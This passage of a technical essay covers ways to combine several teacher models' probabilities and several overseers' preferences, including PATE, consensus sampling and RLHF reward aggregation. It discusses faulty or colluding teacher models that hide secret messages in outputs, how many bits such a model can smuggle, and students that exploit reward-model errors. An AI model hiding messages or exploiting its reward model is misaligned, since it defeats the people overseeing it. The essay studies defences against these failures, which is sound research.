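In the last column of the table, confidence in Yes is 87% under the linear pool and 76% under the logarithmic pool, so at a threshold of 0.8 only the linear pool leads to an answer. The logarithmic pool therefore makes the student more likely to fall below a confidence threshold, even though it makes the student less likely to say "I don't know".

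The threshold is correct only if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose the pool multiplies the correct log-odds by a factor a. A pooled confidence of 1 − c then corresponds to correct odds of

[(1 − c)/c]^(1/a).

With c = 0.1, the student should answer only when the correct odds exceed 9 to 1. If two teachers share all their evidence and the developer multiplies their probabilities, a is 2, and the student answers whenever the correct odds exceed 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75). That threshold would be right if c were 0.25. If the two teachers have independent evidence and an even prior and the developer uses the logarithmic pool, a is ½, and the student answers only when the correct odds exceed 81 to 1 (a probability of 0.988).

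A developer who has held-out questions with known answers can correct this by moving the threshold, without retraining the student. The correction works if the distortion is the same on every question, but no single threshold suits all the questions if the teachers share evidence on only some of them.

A threshold on pooled confidence also can't distinguish teachers who are all unsure from confident teachers who contradict one another. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) compared confidence and disagreement as ways to choose laboratory experiments in a search for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement, instead of the 20% with the lowest confidence, raised the success rate of the rest by 10.7%. This result comes from one dataset and one simple classifier, but it suggests that disagreement can carry information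 that the pooled probability loses.

### Leaving disputed probability unassigned

The pointwise minimum normally rescales the shared probability to sum to one. If the developer skips this step, the leftover probability can stand for abstention. In the running example, the overlap is 0.21, which leaves 0.79 unassigned. In the Yes/No example, the minimums are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01, which leaves 0.89. Both leftovers are large, even though the rules in the table treated "I don't know" so differently.

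*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that any rule that requires support from more than one teacher must include a failure outcome. For example, if every teacher has seen a different patient's records and the prompt asks for a patient's ID number, the teachers have no answer in common.

An earlier method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), protects privacy by withholding a label when too few teachers agree. Each teacher learns from a separate part of a sensitive dataset, and the student learns only from the teachers' votes on public inputs. If nearly all the teachers vote for the same label, no single private record can have decided the result. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) add random noise to the highest vote count and return a label only if the noisy count passes a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of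 the number of teachers. Otherwise the student discards the example. On a task with 150 printed symbols, the teachers left roughly 1,300 of 12,000 examples unlabelled.

Papernot and colleagues found that withholding disputed labels helped both privacy and learning, because those labels reveal more about individual records and are more likely to be wrong. But getting no label for a disputed input doesn't teach the student to abstain, so it may still give a confident answer to a similar one.

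Voting also fails when there are many good answers. If 100 teachers spread their probability evenly over the same 50 answers, each answer gets about two votes, even though the teachers agree completely. *Hot PATE* solves this by giving the teachers the same random numbers. Each teacher still samples from its own distribution, but teachers with identical distributions always choose the same answer. Two teachers with overlap Z agree with probability Z/(2 − Z). In the running example this is 0.12, compared with 0.05 if they choose independently.

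### Passing the case to a demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the leftover probability to ask for help. Their system learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a human expert, while already doing the work. It keeps many models of how the demonstrator might act and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. At each step it proceeds as follows:

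1. It selects the most probable models. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
3. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and learns from that choice.

A smaller α brings in more models, so the system asks for help more often. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models, the system recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the recommendations didn't match their tastes. At one point, the selected models' probabilities for one recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the system made it with probability 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. In most steps, no client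 needed a recommendation.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, and that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right and that α is well below that model's prior probability. The proof bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, not the number of questions, so the system may keep asking forever. The bound grows with 1/α³, so it can be very large when α is small.

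The candidate models here are rival hypotheses about one person, so the demonstrator's choices gradually resolve their disagreement. Teachers with different values or specialities may never converge. Abstaining is a small drawback at first because it brings useful data, but it becomes a permanent one if the teachers keep disagreeing.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply the idea to whole outputs from several models, some of which may be unsafe. Their motivation is harm that nobody can detect by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The developer chooses a number s of the k teachers to count as safe, without knowing which they are, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round works as follows:

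1. Pick a teacher at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that every teacher gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.

If no round accepts an output, the algorithm abstains.

The chance of drawing y in step 1 is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so one round returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values. Let Z be the sum of these averages over all outputs. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so

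probability of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R.

With s = 1, Z is the overlap, which is 0.21 in the running example. The algorithm therefore abstains 79% of the time with one round and 31% with five. It always accepts "I don't know", because both teachers assign it the same probability, but accepts A or B only 2.5% of the time. With five rounds, it returns "I don't know" in 63% of cases and A or B in only 7%.

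The safety guarantee covers every possible set of harmful outputs, so the developer doesn't have to define harm. The probability of a harmful output is at most R, the maximum number of rounds, times the average risk of the s safest teachers. This bound holds because the average of the s lowest probabilities for an output can't exceed its average over the s safest teachers, and there are at most R chances to return it. Suppose two teachers produce insecure code once in 10,000 outputs and a third always does. With s = 2 and R = 5, the risk is at most 1 in 2,000, compared with about a third when sampling from the linear pool.

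More rounds reduce abstention but weaken the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk. They also bound the information a faulty teacher can hide in an output at log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the number of rounds. For five rounds, this is less than three bits.

As a sanity check, Kalai and colleagues tested the method on an image model with 30 prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images, while a third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. Averaging the sources would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one, and it abstained on 37%, 23%, 10% and 0% of the prompts with one, two, three and four rounds respectively. Z is about one half in this set-up, so the formula gives 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%, and the results are consistent with those rates given the small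 sample. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the faulty source gave ordinary images no probability.

Separately trained models may overlap much less. Suppose a text requires repeated choices between two wordings, and one teacher gives the first wording a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.8. The overlap for a single choice is 0.9, but for 1,000 independent choices it is below 0.0001, so the algorithm would almost always abstain. Real choices aren't independent, since a model that starts with one convention tends to keep it. Still, Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained with identical methods had little overlap. They expect the method to work better for short, constrained outputs such as yes/no decisions or chemical formulas.

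Narang and colleagues ran consensus sampling on language models and found that it can abstain on most or all requests. In one experiment, two teachers had learned the same useful habit, but each began its responses with a different unwanted word. The algorithm abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 rounds per request, because each teacher's complete responses were very improbable under the other. In another experiment, one of four teachers had learned from harmful medical advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, the algorithm answered 2 of 80 medical questions. With s = 3 it answered 78, and one of those answers was harmful. The choice of s can therefore matter far more than the number of rounds, but s = 3 is safe only if at least three of the teachers are safe.

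### Can consensus sampling avoid abstaining?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it always returns an output. The modified algorithm stores rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes those that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the largest sum of its n − s highest probabilities, where n is the number of teachers. A milder version flips a coin to choose between abstaining and using this fallback. A fair coin would halve the abstention rate, from 31% to 15% in the running example with five rounds.

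The fallback can return the outputs that the teachers dispute. In the running example, the original algorithm never rejects "I don't know", so every output it rejects is A or B. Removing abstention therefore turns the whole 31% into disputed answers.

The paper's risk bound has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the probability that the fallback returns something harmful. This term can be large, since ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% to 83% of the time in the paper's experiments. The paper treats it as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows.

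The experiments measured how often each method returned a response from a safe model, so an abstention counted as a failure. With a minority of unsafe models, the new method scored 83% and the original 20%. However, the original returned a response from an unsafe model in 8% of cases and the new method in 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, these rates rose to 16% and 32%. The new method is more useful if any response is better than none, but it returns responses from unsafe models about twice as often. The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities, so the rates may differ for models that are actually compromised.

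### What one faulty teacher can do

Under the linear pool, a faulty teacher with weight w can add at most w to the probability of any output, and can remove at most a fraction w of the probability that the other teachers would together assign to a good answer. However, a harmful output gets some probability in the target even if only one teacher assigns it any.

Under the logarithmic pool, the multiplicative pool and the rescaled minimum, a faulty teacher can veto a good answer by giving it a probability near zero. It can also promote a harmful output by vetoing everything else, because rescaling then gives that output nearly all the probability, provided the other teachers don't rule it out completely.

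The table shows both kinds of damage for three equally weighted teachers and three outcomes: a correct answer, "I don't know" and a harmful output. The two sound teachers each assign these outcomes probabilities of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). In the first results column, the faulty teacher promotes the harmful output by assigning (0.009, 0.001, 0.99). In the second, it vetoes the correct answer by assigning (0.0001, 0.9899, 0.01).

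| Rule | Harmful output, when promoted | Correct answer, when vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pointwise minimum, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Pointwise median | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 |
| Consensus sampling, s = 2, five rounds | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The rescaled minimum is the worst rule in both columns. Without rescaling, the harmful output in the first column would keep its probability of 0.01, and nearly all of the remaining 0.99 would go to abstention. Rescaling therefore lets a teacher choose the output by vetoing the alternatives.

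The multiplicative pool keeps the faulty teacher from promoting the harmful output only because the two sound teachers together outweigh this particular report. If the faulty teacher gave each of the other outcomes a probability of one in a million, the pool would give the harmful output 0.99. A developer can limit such vetoes by setting a minimum for every teacher's probabilities before pooling.

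The faulty teacher doesn't affect the median or majority vote here because the two sound teachers agree exactly. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if most of the teachers are safe, the median's risk is at most the sum of the safe teachers' risks divided by their overlap. This guarantee is weak if the safe teachers rarely agree. The median is easy to compute for one token or label, but nobody knows an efficient way to sample from it over whole texts.

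A teacher can also veto a good output because it never learned to produce it. Narang and colleagues trained four teachers, each with its own unwanted opening. Three of them also ended their responses with a joke, which the researchers wanted to keep. The token-level minimum removed the unwanted openings but produced no jokes in 128 responses. Using the third-highest probability for each token, so that support from three teachers was enough, produced 104 jokes and still no unwanted openings.

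This *quorum* rule fails once enough teachers share a fault. In experiments with medical advice, it led to harmful answers to 1, 13 and 36 of 80 questions when one, two and three of the four teachers were badly trained. A stricter rule changes the shared base model's probability for a token only if all the teachers have moved it in the same direction. It led to only 3 or 4 harmful answers in each case, because a single sound teacher could block the others' changes. This stricter rule needs a base model that is safe to fall back on.

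No rule based on agreement helps if all the teachers make the same mistake. In *Unanimously Wrong*, language models discussed medical questions over several rounds. Their final level of agreement hardly distinguished correct conclusions from wrong ones, scoring 0.512 where chance is 0.5. The way the agreement had formed scored 0.696. When the models were given evidence against their conclusions, they changed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and 3% to 6% of the correct ones.

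### Can a student learn to abstain when its teachers disagree?

The closest experiments each leave out part of the problem. PATE trains a student but drops the disputed examples. Narang and colleagues train students on text generated from the minimum and related rules, but they rescale the probabilities at every token, so the students answer every request. The students still keep much of the pool's protection against faulty teachers. In the experiment with unwanted openings, the student produced the desired joke in 301 of 320 responses and the pool in 305, and neither produced any unwanted openings. In a harder experiment, where five of the six medical teachers were badly trained, the student gave 12 harmful answers to 320 requests and the pool gave 5, although differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap.

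*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) comes closer to preserving the leftover probability. For each class, its student learns a single prediction and the width of the interval between the teachers' lowest and highest probabilities. It also learns a factor that locates the prediction within the intervals. In the running example, the intervals for A and B run from 0.01 to 0.80, "I don't know" stays at 0.19, and the prediction is (0.405, 0.405, 0.19). A developer could recover the lowest probabilities from these outputs and use the 0.79 by which their sum falls short of 1 as a signal to abstain. But the method is designed to represent uncertainty and leaves the decision to abstain to whoever uses the student.

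None of these methods trains a student directly on a target that counts the unassigned probability as abstention. A developer could try this by running consensus sampling on a set of prompts, replacing each failure with a refusal, and fine-tuning the student on the results. A student that matched the target would refuse with probability (1 − Z)^R and wouldn't need the teachers at run time.

The safety guarantee would not carry over to the student so easily. If the student moves a total probability of ε from some of the target's outputs to others, its risk can exceed the target's by up to ε. If the target's risk is 1 in 2,000, a 1% mismatch could raise the student's risk to about 1 in 95. Students commonly miss their targets by more than that, so a developer who needs the guarantee would have to keep running the teachers.

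## Can overseers' preferences be pooled like their probabilities?

Two overseers can agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree about whether it is good. One may want a medical answer to be blunt, while the other wants it to be gentle. No later event will show which overseer was right, so there is nothing to calibrate their preferences against. By contrast, an independent check can sometimes settle a disagreement about what a photograph shows.

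Preferences also lack a common scale. Economists describe them with *utilities*, numbers that are higher for outcomes a person values more. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten, or adding a constant, changes none of that person's choices. A group therefore can't interpret a member's utility of 3, as it could a probability of 0.3, until someone decides how to compare one member's gains with another's.

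### Averaging rewards gives a logarithmic pool

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns to score responses as people would, and the student then trains to earn high scores. A KL penalty keeps the student close to a reference model, usually the student as it was before this stage. If q is the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, r the reward, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty, training maximises

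average of r(y) under q − β KL(q || π₀).

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the well-known solution, in which the probability of a response y is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Suppose that training on overseer k's reward alone would give the distribution πₖ. With weights that sum to one, and ∝ meaning "proportional to", the logarithmic pool of these distributions is

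πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(rₖ(y)/β)

π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ ∝ π₀(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × exp([w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)]/β)

= π₀(y) × exp(average reward/β).

The last line is the solution for the averaged reward, so training on that reward gives the same student as training one student per overseer and pooling the students' distributions logarithmically.

For example, let β be 1 and let the reference model give three responses equal probability. Overseer 1 scores them (3, 0, 2) and overseer 2 scores them (0, 3, 2), so the third response is a compromise. Training on overseer 1's reward alone would produce a student with probabilities of about (0.71, 0.04, 0.26), and training on overseer 2's would produce about (0.04, 0.71, 0.26). Training on the average reward gives about (0.27, 0.27, 0.45), which makes the compromise the most likely response although neither overseer ranks it first. A linear pool of the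 two students would leave its probability at 0.26.

The result requires a shared reference model and a shared β. If training on overseer 1's reward used half the β, that reward would count twice as much in the pool. Doubling all of overseer 1's scores has the same effect, so choosing the scale of each overseer's rewards also sets the weights.

### What one reward model learns from people who disagree

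Developers often ask many people which of two responses is better, combine the answers and fit one reward model, so they don't have a separate reward for each overseer. The usual *Bradley–Terry* model assumes that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if people disagree, the fitted rewards rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response.

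Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(people prefer y to z), summed over all rivals z.

The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

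In the following example, C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of overseers | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Utility to the other 40% | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Average utility | 7.6 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest reward because it wins every comparison with its paraphrase, C. Without C, A would beat B 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies especially important for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, although the developer must still decide which responses count as similar.

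Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to *Copeland*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Under Copeland, A would come first.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, the average effect is +1.2, but the mention loses 80% of comparisons. If the benefit were only 2, the average effect would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same, so no method can recover average utility from such data, however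 many comparisons it has.

Borda count agrees with average utility if the differences between people behave like random noise of the same kind for every response. Even when they don't, it has some appeal because it favours responses that few people object to, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that Borda count favours bland responses.

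Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, measures the possible loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained student's average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reports that the distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty is at least about η, where η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. With a penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in η or without limit, depending on which pairs people compare. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are less pessimistic in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which analyses RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards and calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

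*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't give each response a single score, and its distortion is about η/2, the lowest possible if each person makes one comparison. It trains a student whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other student. In the table, that student always chooses A. If overseers split evenly between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The student then gives each response a probability of one third.

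Collecting more comparisons from each person also helps. An even split on one comparison could mean that nobody cares or that two opposing groups care a great deal. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

Real reward models must score responses they have never seen, which creates another problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that is linear in a response's features can rank two responses in the order opposite to the one every annotator gives. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, so it may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit the others better.

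### Average, worst case or variance penalty?

Reward models also make mistakes, and a student can learn to exploit those mistakes (*reward hacking*). One defence is to train several reward models on the same data. Here the disagreement is about facts, because all the models estimate the same people's preferences. If they disagree about a response, some of their scores are probably wrong.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and five much smaller models were trained on its choices. When a language model generated up to 12,500 responses and returned the one with the highest combined score, ensembles improved the result by up to about 30%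 over single reward models. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean still led to reward hacking, while the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent reward hacking. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance.

Hahami and colleagues derive these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight toward the lower scores but pays a price for doing so. If the price has the same strength β as the KL penalty, the combined reward is

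−β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

A very large β gives the mean score, and a very small β gives the lowest score. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is an approximation, which is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

Most of these rewards correspond to familiar pools when substituted into the solution for the student. The table uses the earlier scores of (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2), with β = 1. The optimistic version of the formula omits both minus signs.

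| Combined reward | Scores | Pool of the two students | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic formula | (2.36, 2.36, 2) | Linear | (0.37, 0.37, 0.26) |
| Mean | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | Logarithmic | (0.27, 0.27, 0.45) |
| Pessimistic formula | (0.64, 0.64, 2) | Harmonic mean | (0.17, 0.17, 0.66) |
| Variance penalty, λ = ½ | (0.38, 0.38, 2) | None exactly | (0.14, 0.14, 0.72) |
| Lowest score | (0, 0, 2) | Pointwise minimum | (0.11, 0.11, 0.79) |

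For rules other than the mean, the match with a pool is this simple only because the two sets of scores are mirror images. In general, these rules also depend on the zero point of each reward. Adding 5 to all of overseer 1's scores doesn't affect a student trained on the mean, but it makes overseer 2's score the lowest for every response, so the worst-case rule uses only overseer 2's scores.

The variance penalty can be too severe. In this example, if the two scores for a response differ by more than 4, the penalised reward falls below both of them. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimate at about 71% for an ensemble of five, but they still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to single low scores. Their argument is theoretical, so they explain what each rule assumes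 but don't show which one trains the best student.

None of these rules can detect a mistake that all the reward models share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed.

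*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for the mean. If the errors of n reward models are independent and average to zero, the student's expected true reward approaches the best achievable level at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the shortfall. If the models share a bias, the student converges on whatever the biased average rewards, so adding more similar models does little for a developer who suspects a common bias. The paper also shows that the damage from a given error can grow exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that estimating the risk from common errors requires information from outside the ensemble, such as fresh human judgments of the student's responses.

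Caution can also help when the conflict is between goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. They also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by a score near the bottom of that range. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

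### Protecting the worst-off group

Taking the lowest score across groups of people is meant to guard against unfairness rather than error. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training the student to maximise the worst-off group's expected reward, minus the usual KL penalty. It bases this on the egalitarian principle that a society should raise its lowest utility.

The max-min solution differs from scoring each response by its lowest reward. Suppose β = 1 and the compromise in the earlier example is worth 1 to each overseer instead of 2. Scoring each response by its lowest reward gives (0, 0, 1), so the student chooses the compromise 58% of the time and each overseer expects 1.21. But a student that alternates between the two favourites gives each overseer 1.5 on average. The max-min solution chooses the favourites more often, with probabilities (0.38, 0.38, 0.23), and each overseer expects 1.38.

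Max-min training, which maximises the worst-off group's reward, is still a form of logarithmic pooling. The worst-off group's reward equals the lowest weighted average of all the groups' rewards, and the minimax theorem lets us swap the order of maximising and minimising. The solution is therefore the student we would get by training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with weights that depend on which groups are doing badly. Because max-min training compares reward levels across groups, the solution also depends on the zero point and scale of each group's reward.

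The max-min rule can protect a minority only as well as the reward model represents that minority's preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested the rule on film reviews, where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. As the minority's share of the data shrank, max-min training produced responses that served the minority significantly worse. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that ordinary training, which uses a single averaged reward, also systematically served minority groups less well.

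In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared the minimum, maximum and mean with an adaptive rule that favours groups the model has served badly so far. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, and measured fairness on a scale where 1 means equal rewards for all countries. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the type of reward. The adaptive rule reached about 0.99 with the two best types.

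This is weak evidence for adaptive weights. The rule switches to the plain mean whenever fairness is at least 0.9, so a model with fairness near 0.99 is training on the mean. A model that served every country equally badly would also get a perfect fairness score, so readers need to consider the average reward as well.

### Why overseers may exaggerate

A developer can give forecasters a reason to be honest by scoring their probabilities against what happens. Preferences can't be scored this way, and overseers who care about the student's behaviour may gain by misreporting them.

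Suppose two overseers rate responses A and B from 0 to 10. Overseer 1's honest ratings are 6 and 5, and overseer 2's are 4 and 6. The averages are 5 and 5.5, so B wins. If overseer 1 reports 10 and 0 instead, the averages become 7 and 3, and A wins. Overseer 2 can respond with 0 and 10, making it a tie at 5. The ratings then no longer indicate how strongly either overseer feels.

Asking overseers only for comparisons prevents this kind of exaggeration, but they can still manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. In the example with the paraphrase, the 60% who favour A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's share of wins would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would win with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this weakness from Borda count.

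*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no labeler can expect to get a student they would prefer by misreporting their preferences. A weaker version allows a small gain from misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the Median-of-MLEs, which is based on a median of fitted estimates.

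Medians help when overseers might exaggerate their preferences. If three overseers want answers of 200, 500 and 900 words, the mean is 533, but the third can raise it to the 900 they want by claiming to want 2,000. The median stays at 500 however much the third exaggerates. But the median is robust because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle, so it also wouldn't reflect the low-income students' strong interest in the Pell Grant.

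### When overseers disagree about facts and values together

The classic argument for averaging utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the group and all its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This is because the indifference assumption makes the group's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. A lottery between two options averages the group's expected utility and each member's in the same proportions, so the dependence must be linear. The theorem supports averaging rewards when the overseers agree on the probabilities, but it doesn't determine the weights.

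Pooling preferences fails if the overseers also disagree about the facts. Suppose a student can take an action that has a penalty of 0.1 and whose value depends on an uncertain event. Overseer 1 gives the event a probability of 0.8, overseer 2 gives it 0.2, and the two want opposite things.

| | Probability of the event | Value if it happens | Value if it doesn't | Expected value after the cost |
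|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 0.8 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Overseer 2 | 0.2 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Both overseers want the student to act, but a student that combines their average belief with their average values will decline. This violates the *Pareto principle*, which requires a group to prefer whatever all its members prefer.

Different weights don't solve the problem. If the pooled probability is p, overseer 1's values have weight w and the cost is c, the expected value of acting is

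(2p − 1)(2w − 1) − c.

Both overseers favour acting at any cost below 0.6, so a group that always respects their agreement needs (2p − 1)(2w − 1) to be at least 0.6. If p lies between the two reports, this is possible only when p = 0.8 and w = 1, or when p = 0.2 and w = 0, so the group must take both its beliefs and its values from one overseer.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that if a group pools beliefs and values separately, keeps any beliefs on which everyone agrees, and always satisfies the Pareto principle, one member must dictate its beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for groups whose preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility. Depending on the version of the Pareto principle, either one member dictates the group's beliefs or values, or no rule exists.

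A developer could avoid the conflict by asking each overseer for an overall judgment and averaging those. Both overseers expect acting to be worth 0.5, so the average is 0.5 and the student acts. Ordinary RLHF is similar, because a preference between two responses mixes beliefs with values. But if everyone learned that the event had happened, acting would be worth 0.9 to overseer 1 and −1.1 to overseer 2, an average of −0.1. If they learned that it had not happened, the average would again be −0.1. The group therefore approves an action that it would reject after learning either outcome.

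In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) replies that this kind of agreement shouldn't bind the group. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life, which they would welcome. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Each side's reasons undermine the other's, so Mongin calls their agreement spurious and denies that it gives an outside organisation any reason to build the bridge.

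The reply is persuasive if the developer treats approval as evidence that an action is good, but less so if the overseers have the authority to decide. Mongin himself distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a unanimous decision by citizens is legitimate whatever their reasons.

He considers applying the principle only when the members agree on both the probabilities and the values behind their preference. Non-dictatorial rules are then possible again. To apply this restriction, a developer would have to ask overseers what they expect to happen as well as which response they prefer, since approval alone doesn't show whether they have the same reasons.

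But Mongin doubts that a group should always adopt a probability, even when all its members agree on it. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white, and two people each draw one in private and put it back. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both people report 0.1, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. A linear pool of their reports would still give 0.1.

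*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) also requires the group's preferences to change by Bayesian updating as evidence arrives. Under a minimal version of the Pareto principle and a continuity condition, the only rules that remain average the members' values linearly and pool their beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, the geometric pool of the overseers' 0.8 and 0.2 is also 0.5, so a student that followed such a rule would again decline to act.
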